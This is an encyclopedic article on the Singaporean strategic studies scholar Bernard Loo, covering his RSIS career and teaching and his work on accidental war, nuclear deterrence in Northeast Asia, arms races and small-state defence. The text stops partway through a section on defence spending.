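# Bernard Fook Weng Loo: career and work in strategic studies

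## Education, posts and teaching

Bernard Fook Weng Loo, who also publishes as Bernard F.W. Loo, is a Singapore scholar of strategic studies, the study of how states use or threaten armed force for political ends. He has written mainly about accidental wars, the defence of small states and the military uses of new technology. He works at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). According to his RSIS staff profile, whose latest entry is a 2026 book, he is a Senior Fellow in the Military Studies Programme and coordinates the school's Master of Science (MSc) in strategic studies. The Military Studies Programme is part of the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), from which RSIS grew.

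Loo took an honours degree in social sciences at the National University of Singapore and a master's degree at the Australian National University. He completed his doctorate in 2002 at the Department of International Politics of the University of Wales, Aberystwyth. The profile has no dates for the first two degrees and no thesis title. In 2005 the Edwin Mellen Press published his monograph *Middle Powers and Accidental Wars*, with a preface by Colin McInnes, a professor of international politics at Aberystwyth. The dates and preface would fit a revised thesis, but the publisher does not describe the book as one.

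The profile also does not give the year Loo joined IDSS. His first listed piece in the commentary series that RSIS now runs is dated 7 May 2003, and he held a post at the institute by July 2005.

### IDSS and RSIS

Loo described the origins of his institute, IDSS, in *IDSS At 25* (2021), an RSIS commentary for its 25th anniversary. Tony Tan returned to Singapore's cabinet in 1995 as Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence. Loo writes that Singapore then faced uncertainty, although many people had expected a "peace dividend" after the Soviet Union collapsed and Western governments began shrinking their armed forces. It was unclear whether the United States would stay committed to the security of the Asia-Pacific, and small wars were breaking out in many parts of the world. The Western cuts also left arms makers with surplus stock and spare capacity, so modern weapons flooded the global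 market. Tan concluded that the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) would benefit from another source of geopolitical analysis, and he launched IDSS to provide it. RSIS's *IDSS 25th Anniversary* (2021) gives the launch date as 30 July 1996.

The founding director of IDSS was S R Nathan, then ambassador to the United States and later President of Singapore, who had earlier headed the foreign ministry and MINDEF's intelligence division. Nathan wanted research that would offer policy makers alternative thinking on security and foreign affairs. He also wanted degree programmes that would gradually build a community of scholars and practitioners, and regular contact with institutes elsewhere so that researchers could test their ideas on outsiders. IDSS was therefore both a graduate school and a think tank from the start. Loo calls this a "hybrid" and says that Nathan, aware of how hard it would be to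 build, took advice from academics with policy-making experience, including Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University and Lawrence Freedman of King's College London.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the institute expanded its original brief to include terrorism as a separate subject, and a separate centre for terrorism research opened in February 2004. IDSS became the core of RSIS in January 2007 and remains one of the school's centres.

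Loo wrote his commentary as a member of staff to mark an anniversary, so it is not an independent assessment. He is well placed to describe what the founders intended, and he writes that IDSS exists to ask difficult and even inconvenient questions. But he gives no example of its analysis changing a policy or displeasing the ministry.

### Posts and titles

Author notes under RSIS commentaries list Loo's posts at several dates. In July 2005, under a piece on the American armed forces, RSIS described him as Assistant Professor and Coordinator of the Revolution in Military Affairs Programme at IDSS. The revolution in military affairs (RMA) is the claim that new technology, chiefly information technology since the 1991 Gulf War, is radically changing how forces organise and fight. By December 2010 he was Associate Professor of War and Strategy at IDSS, according to the note under RSIS's *Reviewing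 Military Education in SAF* (2010). The note under a May 2011 commentary, Loo (2011), lists the same post.

By August 2013 Loo, still an Associate Professor, had become Coordinator of the Military Studies Programme, according to RSIS's conference report *15th Asia Pacific Programme for Senior Military Officers (APPSMO)* (2013). The same report lists Emrys Chew as coordinator of the MSc in strategic studies. By August 2021 Loo was Senior Fellow and Coordinator of the MSc, according to the author note under his anniversary commentary. He has kept both titles since. Chang Jun Yan now heads the Military Studies Programme.

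Two outside websites use the older title. The Conversation calls Loo an Associate Professor and concurrent coordinator of the MSc, and International Policy Digest calls him Associate Professor in Strategic Studies. Neither page is dated, but both sites ran an article of his on South Korea, which The Conversation published in April 2017. RSIS has not explained the change to Senior Fellow, but Loo is not the only person whose title changed this way. Pascal Vennesson, a Professor in the 2013 conference report, is also listed as a Senior Fellow in the current staff list of the Military Studies Programme. The titles alone do not show that Loo was promoted or demoted.

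### The master's degree

RSIS defines the subject of its *MSc (Strategic Studies)* a little more broadly than usual, to include organised force used by non-state actors as well as states. The degree centres on military power, but students also need some politics, history, economics, psychology, geography, logistics and tactics. RSIS designed it for defence and security professionals who need a broader education and for civilians who need to understand defence. RSIS expects graduates to go into the armed forces, government ministries, the defence industry, journalism, research and international organisations.

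RSIS's *Curriculum* lists two core courses, fifteen primary courses and several dozen electives for the degree Loo coordinates, and many of the electives belong to the school's other degrees. Students can specialise in terrorism studies or in technology and security, and earn a certificate by taking four courses from a set list, or two courses and a dissertation. The school's description of the degree does not set out the coordinator's duties.

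Loo's profile lists two modules, S6005 and S6040, which appear in the curriculum with the prefix SR. The Analysis of Defence and Security Policies (S6005) is one of the two core courses. According to RSIS's *Course Descriptions*, it covers how and why policy makers decide which national interests they must defend, how they can defend them, and how measures meant to secure a state can create problems that undermine its overall security. The class opens with a conceptual briefing. Students then split into small teams, act as security officials and develop proposals for a situation that is as realistic as a classroom allows. By the end, they should be able to model the factors that shape a state's security policy and use the model to think about how that policy might change.

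Intelligence in Peace and War (S6040) is a primary course. It starts from the complaint that intelligence is the "missing dimension" of international studies. Students examine how intelligence work proceeds, where it goes wrong, how reliable its findings are, and the moral and political dilemmas it raises. Both modules count towards the certificate in terrorism studies.

### Teaching the armed forces

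Many of the people who study these subjects at NTU are soldiers. The Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) and the university launched a joint master's scheme in 2008. Pioneer reported on its first 35 graduates, whose degrees included strategic studies. According to NTU's *CSC Phase 1 FAQs*, mid-career officers now spend January to October at the Goh Keng Swee Command and Staff College and can begin a full-time master's degree in November. Those who go straight on to the MSc in strategic studies must first pass two of its core courses at the college, The Evolution of Strategic Thought and The Analysis of Defence and Security Policies. Officers can carry over up to four courses in all, according to NTU's *S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS)*, and then complete the remaining courses and an independent study.

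NTU's *CSC Phase 1 Courses* lists a staff college course that closely resembles one of Loo's two modules. Its description nearly matches the one RSIS publishes, except that the college asks officers to model the security policy of their own states. The description names no lecturer, so it is unclear whether Loo teaches the college's version.

Loo's clearer link to military teaching is through RSIS's Military Studies Programme, which he coordinated in 2013 and where he remains on the staff. RSIS's *Military Studies Programme* dates the programme's founding to 2012 and traces it to an earlier Institute of Defence Studies that educated senior SAF officers. The programme is now the SAF's strategic partner in professional military education. Its staff teach strategic studies and international relations at the staff college, the Officer Cadet School, the SAF Advanced Schools and the school for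 warrant officers. According to NTU's *Military Studies and Geopolitics Programme*, cadets work at the standard of school-leaving examinations and staff-college officers at that of a master's degree. There is no record of which of these classes Loo has personally taught.

At the 2013 Asia-Pacific Programme for Senior Military Officers (APPSMO), Loo shared a session on defining war with Beatrice Heuser of the University of Reading. The meeting brought 54 officers and defence planners from 25 countries to Singapore to discuss the future of war. APPSMO is a week of talks and exchanges that Nathan began in 1999, and RSIS's *APPSMO 2025* (2025) reports its 26th edition.

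According to the conference report, Loo began his talk with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view of war as a clash of two opposing wills. On this view, winning battles is only a means of breaking the enemy's will. Strategy does this by attacking the enemy's centre of gravity, which may be its army or a mixture of moral and psychological strengths. Loo argued that such an attack succeeds only if people also accept the attacker's account of victory, since victory and defeat depend more on how people perceive events than on the facts. War becomes a contest of narratives, which people have conveyed through uniforms, armour and war paint as well as texts. Cheap information technology lets individuals join the contest, and Loo concluded that war is no longer the activity of competing states.

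The argument does not fully support its last step. Individuals can now take part, but states have not necessarily withdrawn. In the preceding session, Vennesson had concluded more cautiously that forces outside the state system shape war alongside rival states.

In *Reviewing Military Education in SAF*, Loo considered what cheap cameras and fast networks mean for the ordinary soldier. By the end of 2010, the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) had built a system of continuing education for its officers from junior to senior rank. Loo welcomed this but argued that it did not go far enough, because every soldier now needed to understand the strategic setting of an operation.

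The operations themselves had changed. Armed forces had traditionally fought over territory or access to resources, whereas humanitarian interventions and peace operations had less to do with geography and lacked any clear measure of success. Troops' behaviour was also more exposed to public scrutiny, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection could report on it, and aid agencies and human rights groups were often present. Finally, the SAF was connecting its forces through information networks, so that soldiers at every level would see the same picture of the battlefield and could call on support previously unavailable to them. Loo linked this to the idea of the "strategic corporal", a low-ranking soldier whose actions have strategic consequences. A private with that much influence who misjudges the purpose of a mission can damage it, and Loo thought the result would probably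 be disastrous for Singapore.

Each premise is plausible, and Loo qualifies the most ambitious one, the soldier's new reach, with "at least in theory". He gives less support for his prediction of disaster. He cites no SAF operation that a single soldier's mistake had harmed, and he does not say what privates should study or how a conscript force would find the time to teach them. He also does not discuss whether stricter rules and closer supervision would prevent such mistakes more easily than education. By early May 2011, one serviceman's conduct had become a national matter in Singapore, though a minor one, after a conscript let his maid carry his backpack. Loo thought the incident might eventually weaken national confidence in the SAF if the force handled it badly, but he added that one episode would not necessarily do so.

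### Talks, editorial work and commentaries

Defence institutions and conferences have invited Loo to speak in China, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines and Taiwan. RSIS lists the countries without dates or topics. He is also an honorary member of the editorial board of *Taiwan Defense Affairs*, which published an article of his in 2003. A book he edited on military transformation was translated into Chinese for the Taiwanese military.

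He has also written for readers outside the university, with commentaries in *The Straits Times* in Singapore, *The Nation* in Thailand and the *New Straits Times* in Malaysia. The RSIS profile lists 42 pieces in the school's own commentary series, of which 34 date from 2003 to 2011, with a peak of seven in 2005, and only eight from 2013 to 2023. He continued to publish as these commentaries became less frequent. Four of his edited books date from 2021 or later, and in the summer of 2025 he wrote two pieces for IDSS Papers, a series the institute had started for its anniversary.

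## Accidental war, deterrence and nuclear weapons

Loo's early research concerned strategic stability, which Cold War strategists had studied almost entirely as a nuclear problem. He asked what keeps the peace between states with conventional forces, and how pressure, miscalculation or loss of control over a crisis can lead them into an accidental war, one that policymakers do not want. He published his theory in a 2003 journal article and in the 2005 monograph *Middle Powers and Accidental Wars*. Loo's RSIS biography gives the book's title as *Medium Powers and Accidental Wars*, but the publisher and the school's own catalogue use *Middle Powers*.

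### How a war nobody wants can start

Loo (2003) argued in *Geography and Strategic Stability* that geography affects the risk of war at two levels. Policymakers consider conflict more likely where territory is disputed, a common problem among former colonies that inherited badly drawn borders. Military planners study geography to identify weaknesses and judge which operations are feasible and how soon an attack might come. A state with little territory to fall back on may feel compelled to strike first, while difficult terrain can rule out an attack. These effects change with technology and each side's forces.

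Gustav Gressel wrote a German-language review of Loo's article for a publication on the Austrian defence ministry's website. He thought the article a good overview of a very large subject but complained that Loo never says exactly what strategic stability is. If it only means that states refrain from using force, Gressel objected, then a state that cannot attack openly might sponsor guerrillas or terrorists instead, and might later lose control of them. There is no record of a reply from Loo, but the book defines stability as a condition in which policymakers do not feel pressed into knee-jerk decisions about using force. This definition leaves the problem of proxies unresolved, since a government can decide to arm guerrillas after calm deliberation.

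According to the publisher's description of *Middle Powers and Accidental Wars*, Loo objected that the older idea of stability was conflated with the general question of why wars happen, focused too much on arms racing and crisis management, and was mostly about nuclear strategy. His framework starts with geography and strategic culture, meaning the outlook on force that leaders inherit from their country's past. Both shape how a state identifies its enemies and judges the threat from them. Loo then examines how each side interprets the other's military doctrine and how well its intelligence and early warning work, and finally turns to politics as the trigger.

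In the preface, Colin McInnes agreed that theorists had neglected conventional stability, although conventional wars keep occurring despite their cost. Ian Bellany of Lancaster University praised the book's "highly pertinent case studies", but neither the publisher's description nor the chapter headings name the cases. The publisher printed both comments as endorsements, and there is no record of an independent review.

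Loo's clearest full account of how an unplanned war can start is in RSIS's *Strategic Instability in Korea* (2010), written after North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong. Loo argues that strategic culture determines whether two leaderships regard each other with suspicion, while geography and the military balance determine how safe they feel. Mountains, wide rivers and open sea are reassuring until the neighbour acquires missiles that can cross them. Loo compares these three conditions to fuel, tinder and oxygen, which need a spark to start a fire, and the spark is political. Leaders who face a challenge at home may be tempted to create a distraction abroad, and if both leaderships are in trouble, miscalculation becomes much more likely. A small exchange of fire across the border can then grow into a war that neither government planned.

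Korea has most of the conditions that could lead to accidental war. Seoul lies within range of Northern artillery, and the South's stronger conventional forces give the North a reason to seek nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The mountains down the middle of the peninsula slightly reduce the risk because they hinder quick, decisive operations. Loo argued that the armistice had lasted because neither leadership faced a serious domestic challenge. In the South, Syngman Rhee and Park Chung Hee suppressed dissent, and elections later gave people a way to express it. In 2010, Loo was worried about the North's next leader, Kim Jong Un, who was almost unknown and would need time to establish control.

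The South's history fits this explanation badly. Mass protests drove Rhee from office in 1960 and Park's own intelligence chief killed him in 1979, yet the armistice held both times, as it did through Kim's succession. Loo could answer that the worst danger needs trouble on both sides of the border at once, and that he was describing a risk, not forecasting a war. But the theory is hard to test unless someone can measure domestic trouble without looking at whether war followed, because otherwise it can be made to fit either outcome.

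Loo's 2010 RSIS commentary also departs from the book. It defines stability as a condition in which states' security strategies do not change, rather than as freedom from hasty decisions. It also includes the military balance among three basic conditions, whereas the book directed attention away from armaments.

### Arms races and modernisation

Loo applied a strict test to claims that weapons purchases were themselves a danger. In RSIS's *Arms Races in Asia?* (2010), he wrote that an arms race requires two states that acknowledge each other as adversaries, build their forces to fight each other, and respond to each other's purchases. If one acquires attack submarines, for example, the other looks for better submarines or for weapons to hunt them. He noted that almost all scholars accept the Anglo-German naval race of the early twentieth century as a case, while the Soviet-American nuclear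 competition is more disputed.

By this test, earlier alarms about Southeast Asia were mistaken. In the 1980s, its air forces bought supersonic fighters that used technology from the early 1970s, and they did not acquire the refuelling aircraft needed to fight far from home. They were replacing obsolete equipment, or perhaps buying prestige. In the 1990s, Western defence cuts made modern weapons cheap just as Asian economies were growing. Loo thought the purchases of 2010 also had plausible explanations other than an arms race, such as the long neglect of the region's navies, and he recommended monitoring the situation without alarm.

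His RSIS colleague Richard Bitzinger had read the evidence differently a year earlier. In *Military Modernization in the Asia-Pacific*, Bitzinger (2009) argued that since the mid-1990s many of the region's forces had gone beyond replacing old equipment and gained new abilities, including stealth, long-range attack and the projection of force abroad. The two accounts are compatible, since Bitzinger describes what states bought and Loo's test concerns their relations with each other. Still, Loo dismissed the alarm of the 1980s partly because states were not buying the means to project power. He concedes that some began to do so in the 1990s, which weakens that part of his case. RSIS also lists, without an abstract, a chapter by Loo on modernisation and arms races in a 2013 book about Southeast Asian navies.

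### Living with North Korea's bomb

Loo's first commentaries on nuclear weapons in Northeast Asia were fairly calm. After South Korea disclosed research into enriched uranium, he wrote in *How to Avoid a Nuclear Arms Race in Northeast Asia* (RSIS, 2004) that a regional arms race had become possible, "however slight" the chance.

North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had a usable nuclear weapon. Writing for RSIS that March, Loo rejected the common view that the North Korean government was irrational. He argued that Pyongyang feared the United States and wanted foreign aid and an American guarantee of its security. In his view, the weapons programme was a form of blackmail, made more effective by a reputation for erratic behaviour. He added that public displays of anxiety abroad only encouraged Pyongyang to hold out for more.

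He therefore proposed that Washington give the guarantee and let North Korea keep its arsenal, on the absolute condition that it never sold weapons to terrorists. Intelligence agencies would watch all traffic in and out of the country, and any attempted sale would bring military retaliation. Loo saw no evidence of links with al-Qaeda, though he admitted that this "could change overnight". The plan depends heavily on this monitoring, but he does not explain how agencies could reliably detect a small cargo leaving such a closed country.

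In RSIS's *Living with a Nuclear North Korea* (2006), Loo asked whom Pyongyang might attack and when. He argued that bombing the South would destroy the industry that made reunification worthwhile, and that China was the North's only possible friend. North Korea was most likely to attack if it faced an imminent American invasion or the collapse of the regime, but any nuclear strike would lead to the regime's destruction. Loo thought North Korea deserved punishment for breaking its agreements, but that punishment would not disarm it or dissuade others, such as Iran. He wrote that the world might have to "learn to live with" a nuclear North Korea.

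He was also not very worried that other states would follow North Korea in acquiring nuclear weapons. He wrote that states acquire them for many reasons besides a neighbour's arsenal, and that South Africa, Brazil, Libya and South Korea had all given up nuclear ambitions. If Japan and South Korea did build nuclear weapons, he argued, they would quickly outstrip North Korea, leaving it the weaker party again. Eleven years later, however, he thought such proliferation could be catastrophic.

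### Why a few bombs are not enough

Loo explained the reasoning behind the later position in *The Terrible Allure of Nuclear Weapons* (RSIS, 2009), written after reports of a nuclear programme in Myanmar. If possession alone deterred nuclear attack, he argued, every nuclear power would need only one bomb. The prospect of retaliation deters an attacker, so the victim must have weapons that survive the first strike. That takes a very large arsenal, hardened silos, or mobile launchers that are difficult to find, such as submarines. A state with a small, vulnerable force can instead try to launch before the enemy's missiles land, but this requires satellites and a fast chain of command.

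Neither method is cheap, so nuclear weapons do not offer the savings that tempt poorer governments. They are also awkward to use against a state that has none, because a government that answered a conventional attack with a nuclear one would break a restraint that has lasted since 1945 and become an outcast. Loo concluded that a state seeking nuclear weapons makes itself more vulnerable to attack.

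In RSIS's *Managing a Nuclear North Korea* (2017), Loo applied this reasoning to the proposal that Japan and South Korea should arm themselves with nuclear weapons. Its supporters expected a regional version of mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Loo doubted that MAD had kept the Cold War peace. The United States spread its weapons among bombers, submarines and land-based missiles so that some would survive a first strike. The Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles, and Loo inferred from this that it planned a single overwhelming attack.

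His stronger argument was that governments in Northeast Asia would have less time to respond to a missile attack than the superpowers, which had about 30 minutes' warning. In November 1979, a computer fault led American officials to believe that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. By Loo's account, the president would have had five to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and finding the error took about six. Missiles in Northeast Asia would have far less distance to cover, and the new arsenals would probably be too small to survive a first strike, so governments would feel pressure to use their weapons before losing them, even in a minor crisis. His work on accidental war describes a similar danger, in which leaders are rushed into a decision they would not otherwise make.

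In early 2023, South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol said his country would consider developing nuclear weapons, as RSIS's *Can ROK Nuclearize Without International Support?* (2023) reported. Loo responded to such signals a week later in RSIS's *Nuclear Arsenals Not the Strategic Answer for Japan and South Korea* (2023). He took Japan's and South Korea's fears seriously. North Korea had carried out four missile tests in 2020 and more than 90 in 2022, and Japan had counted 571 Chinese military flights into its air defence identification zone between March and December 2021. Loo concluded that the American nuclear umbrella had failed to deter this behaviour.

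Loo still thought national arsenals would make matters worse. Washington and Moscow had developed hotlines, arms treaties and missile-test notifications, partly by trial and error, and both could retaliate after a first strike. Seoul and Pyongyang, or Tokyo and Beijing, would start without these protections. The point is more convincing for Korea than for China, whose large and growing arsenal gives it less reason to fear losing all its nuclear weapons in a Japanese attack. Loo ended by calling for "greater strategic imagination" but proposed no alternative policy.

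### Missiles that leave no warning

In *The "Absolute Weapon" at 80*, Loo (2025) extends the argument from the number of nuclear states to the kinds of weapons they own. The title comes from the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that nuclear weapons could have almost no useful purpose except to prevent war. Loo points out that they have not prevented clashes between India and Pakistan, and that governments also use them to extract concessions by appearing more willing than their opponents to risk disaster. Some nuclear weapons, such as the artillery of the 1950s and the low-yield neutron bomb, are meant for use in battle, and he fears that smaller warheads will make nuclear attacks more likely.

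Loo worries most about road-mobile, solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which Russia, China and North Korea all deploy. During the Cold War, satellites could watch known launch sites for signs of a coming launch, such as the fuelling of liquid-propelled missiles. Solid-fuel missiles do not need that preparation, and mobile ones can launch from almost anywhere. These missiles are designed to survive an attack, but because their launch is harder to detect in advance, they can also make the other side fear a sudden attack. Loo recalls the night in September 1983 when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false.

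This is in tension with the 2009 RSIS commentary, in which Loo listed mobile, hard-to-detect launchers among the things that make deterrence work, but the two claims can both be true. A mobile force relieves its owner of the pressure to fire early but gives an opponent less warning. If both sides have one, neither needs to act on a doubtful alarm. The danger Loo describes is greatest when only one side can hide its missiles, as might happen if a new nuclear state faced an established one.

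### The case for more nuclear states

The American scholar Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument on the other side in a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better". He argued that nuclear weapons make war look so destructive that states avoid any conflict that might lead to their use. He also argued that a state that can deter attack has no need to fight for greater security, which removes a major cause of war.

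Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean ambassador-at-large, applied similar reasoning to Japan and South Korea in *The Washington Post* in October 2017. Two of Loo's colleagues, Graham Ong-Webb and Nah Liang Tuang, defended Kausikan in RSIS's *Nuclearised Northeast Asia* (2017), four days after Loo's commentary. They wrote that it was too late to destroy North Korea's arsenal with a pre-emptive strike because its launchers had become mobile. They also argued that Tokyo and Seoul could not rely on American promises, which Britain and France had doubted before them. Kausikan accepted that a six-way balance would be difficult to reach but expected it to be stable once established. Ong-Webb and Nah also cited Barry Buzan's view that the threat of near-total destruction overrides cultural differences. If Buzan is right, strategic culture, which is prominent in Loo's early work, matters much less between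 nuclear powers.

In South Korea, the argument begins with doubts about the American guarantee. *Why South Korea Shouldn't Go Nuclear*, published by APLN, a network that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, describes the fear among some conservatives that Washington "will not sacrifice Los Angeles for Seoul". Some of them want the United States to return the tactical nuclear weapons it withdrew in 1991, or to share control of weapons as it does in NATO. A national arsenal would go further, because South Korea could retaliate without depending on an American president's decision.

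Waltz and Loo disagree mainly over what deters an attacker. Waltz thinks fear of the consequences is enough, while Loo requires weapons that would survive a first strike. Loo's Soviet example does not settle the matter, because if Moscow rejected MAD and still held back, fear may have worked without the doctrine. North Korea is also hard to reconcile with his position. In 2006 he thought that its nuclear threat might be one of the few ways it could avert an American attack, although its first few weapons fell far short of the standard he set in 2009.

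Ong-Webb and Nah stress that nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a nuclear war, while Loo stresses how close false alarms came to causing one. The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence of safety, since a single failure would be enough to cause one, but the false alarms he cites involved superpowers with large arsenals and intercontinental distances between them. India and Pakistan, as neighbours with smaller forces, are a closer comparison for Northeast Asia. Their clashes have not led to nuclear use, which counts against the more alarming parts of Loo's forecast.

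The same clashes support Loo on a narrower point. Arms Control Wonk's *Korea* (2010) describes an old view among Western strategists that nuclear weapons make all-out war less likely but may encourage limited fighting, and applies it to both South Asia and Korea. This is consistent with Waltz's theory, because he was concerned with wars that might turn nuclear. If so, a South Korean bomb might do little to stop the shelling, sinkings and missile tests that make acquiring one attractive. Such incidents also do not prove that the American umbrella has failed at its main task of deterring a major attack.

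The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which found that strategic elites in both countries remained sceptical about acquiring nuclear weapons. If one country acquired them, however, support in the other could rise quickly, perhaps more than it would after a cut in American troops. This fits poorly with Loo's reassurance in 2006 that a neighbour's arsenal is only one motive among many, and it makes the regional standoff he described in 2017 easier to imagine.

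## The defence of Singapore and other small states

A small state has to deter attackers with few people and little land, and the effort can damage the economy that pays for it. Singapore covers about 730 square kilometres, so its army has almost nowhere to retreat, and its closest neighbours, Malaysia and Indonesia, are far larger. *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (2026) says that Singapore needs conscription because it has too few people to rely on regulars and volunteers, and that its lack of resources makes it dependent on trade and vulnerable to disruption from abroad.

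Singapore has nevertheless built an expensive force. Its reported defence budget for 2009 was larger than those of Malaysia and Indonesia combined, according to the thesis *Singapore's Defense Policy*, which concludes that heavy spending made the new state less vulnerable in its early years. Loo has written about the forces Singapore chose and the cost of maintaining them.

### Shrimp, porcupine and dolphin

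Singaporeans often describe their country's changing military posture through three animals. Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister, introduced the shrimp in a 1966 speech at the University of Singapore, which *LKY's 1966 poisonous shrimp analogy* recounts in Petir, the ruling party's magazine. Lee said that some shrimps survive among bigger fish because they are poisonous. Likewise, a larger state might be able to swallow Singapore, but it would suffer for it.

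In the 1970s this meant preparing for intense fighting in the city itself, so that an invader would face unacceptable losses, according to the New Straits Times (2017). Chang Jun Yan calls this deterrence by punishment in *Singapore's Defense Metamorphoses* (The National Interest, 2023). He quotes the view that the SAF had little choice, because it lacked the manpower, firepower and mobility for offensive operations. The drawback was that an invader would suffer these losses only after entering Singapore, so even a successful defence would have left much of it in ruins.

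The porcupine strategy of the 1980s was meant to keep fighting away from the city. Singapore planned to project limited power into nearby seas and, if necessary, to strike first and move the conflict beyond its own territory. The strategy required forces that could move and attack abroad. It also created the pressure to strike first that Loo described in his work on accidental war.

According to the New Straits Times, the SAF has been developing ideas since the mid-2000s that resemble the "dolphin" model. In this model, a networked force combines precision weapons, manoeuvre and better information with defence diplomacy, or regular contact and cooperation with other countries' armed forces.

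Loo wrote two chapters on these changes. He prepared *Explaining Changes in Singapore's Military Doctrines* (2004) for a congress in November 2003, and *Maturing the Singapore Armed Forces* (2009) for a book on Goh Chok Tong's years as prime minister. The earlier chapter distinguishes material explanations, based on things such as money, weapons and geography, from ideational ones, based on beliefs. RSIS lists both chapters without abstracts, and there is no public summary of the causes Loo identified or how much weight he gave to each.

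Other accounts offer evidence for both kinds of explanation. The SAF's early weakness is a material reason for the shrimp. In a 2021 book that Loo edited, the historian Weichong Ong argues that the SAF's outlook also changed: the early SAF was preoccupied with survival and the vulnerability of a small island, but by the 1990s it had become confident in its abilities and willing to work with foreign partners. The two explanations are hard to separate, because better weapons give a force good reason to feel more confident.

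The animal metaphors also make the history look neater than it was. Chang quotes a dissenting view that nothing really changed in the early 1980s, when the porcupine supposedly replaced the shrimp. He thinks looking for a fourth animal to represent the next SAF "may be a fool's errand", since the threats have become too complex for a single image.

MINDEF's *Defence Policy and Diplomacy* calls deterrence and diplomacy the twin pillars of Singapore's defence. Chang, Adrian Ang U-Jin and Loo wrote about the SAF's part in international security order in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer* (2025), an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*. The RSIS entry for the article has no abstract, so it does not set out the article's claim, method or evidence.

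### Paying for deterrence

Goh Keng Swee, Singapore's first defence minister, had already run the finance ministry and knew what the new state could afford. Loo contributed a chapter on Goh and the emergence of the modern Singapore Armed Forces to a 2012 book about Goh's public service. RSIS has no abstract for the chapter, so it is unclear how Loo treated the principle that defence must not bankrupt the state. Singapore's defence ministry still describes its approach to spending as "prudent and stable".

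A state can also try to recover some of the cost by making weapons at home. In their July 2004 working paper, *Examining the defence industrialization*, Adrian Kuah and Loo asked how Singapore had built its arms industry and how that industry was related to economic growth. They placed its development in the context of the SAF's growth and the country's wider defence policy. Loo's RSIS profile lists the paper without Kuah's name, but the library catalogue credits both men and gives the date as 2009.

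Defence spending can either raise or slow economic growth. According to an RSIS economic commentary written soon after military budgets rose sharply around the world in 2002, such spending raises output in the short term because suppliers and workers spend the money they receive from the government. The long-term effect is less certain, because the same money and skills could have gone into civilian industry.

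In a study of Singapore's arms industry, Palavenis (2022) cites Kuah and Loo for the view that the industry creates jobs, skills and technology. Palavenis presents this as the opposite of what the economist Emile Benoit found. The contrast is puzzling, since Benoit is best known for finding that developing countries with heavier defence burdens tended to grow faster. The citation also does not show whether Singapore gained more from its arms industry than it would have from using the same engineers elsewhere.

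Writing for the Brenthurst Foundation in 2017, an RSIS analyst argued more broadly that national service, the arms industry and the use of soldiers for civilian work all supported Singapore's development. The argument is plausible, but Singapore's economy also grew for many other reasons, and it is hard to tell from one country's history how much defence contributed.

Local production has reduced Singapore's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. Palavenis found that local organisations made 25 of the army's 84 types of equipment and 10 of the navy's 26. The air force imported almost everything. Novella and Harjani (2026), in *Considerations for the Evolution of Singapore's Defence Industrial Strategy*, describe this as selective specialisation, backed by foreign partnerships and directed at the SAF's own needs. They add that new producers such as South Korea and Turkey now present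 both competition and opportunities.

### A textbook for small states

Loo's most ambitious attempt to look beyond Singapore is *Strategy and Defence Policy for Small States*, an edited book that RSIS launched in November 2021 for its 25th anniversary. According to World Scientific, its publisher, students in small countries can find the standard texts alien because those texts deal with states that have far more money, people and weapons. The book uses Clausewitz's distinction between the logic of strategy, which is the same everywhere, and its grammar, which depends on circumstances. Every state has to allow for geography, for example, but Singapore lacks the land that a large country can give up to gain time.

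Loo wrote the introduction and four of the seven chapters, on geography, strategic culture, military modernisation and the changing character of war. The chapter on modernisation covers ten Southeast Asian states and considers the delay between a major producer, such as the United States or Russia, developing a weapon and smaller forces adopting it. Ong wrote the chapter on the SAF's history, Alistair Cook wrote about military help after disasters, and Hikaru Yamashita of the University of Shizuoka wrote about peace operations. The book is a core text for the MSc that Loo coordinates and for the SAF's command and staff course.

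Rogulis (2023), a doctoral student at Lithuania's military academy, welcomed the book as a correction to a literature that mostly concerns Western states. He thought Cook's chapter showed well how European governments use soldiers in disasters as a last resort, while Southeast Asian governments regard them as an acceptable and cheaper option. But he found that small states barely appear in Yamashita's chapter. He also thought strategy's grammar should include political systems, bureaucracy and economics as well as history, culture and geography.

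Rogulis also questioned Loo's account of victory, in which strategy aims to make an opponent concede defeat. He pointed to the 2008 war in Georgia and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, where limited operations weakened an opponent or blocked its goals without defeating it completely. The objection is especially relevant to small states such as Singapore, which does not need to defeat a larger neighbour outright if it can make an attack fail or do the attacker too much harm. This was the idea behind the poisonous shrimp.

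E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, written about six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, recommends it but makes a more basic criticism, that there was "hardly any attempt to theorise 'the small state'" and so the promised grammar was missing. Loo and his colleagues say little about how geography affects islands in particular, which is surprising because they are based on one. The reviewer added that most small states have no modern weapons and many have no army.

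On the publisher's page, Lukas Milevski of Leiden University is more favourable, saying that much of the book "transfers readily to other small states". This claim is most convincing for countries such as Lithuania, which have armies and fear an invasion. Singapore, unusually, can afford advanced aircraft and submarines, and a posture that depends on them gives little guidance to a poor small state. The book does not need to solve this problem as a textbook for officers in Singapore, but its title suggests a wider scope.

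### The argument over 5 per cent

At the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence summit in Singapore, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged America's Asian allies and partners to spend 5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence, citing NATO members as an example. Loo (2025) replied that June, in *Insisting on 5% GDP Spending on Defence Is Lazy Strategic Thinking*, that governments should care more about what they buy than how much they spend.

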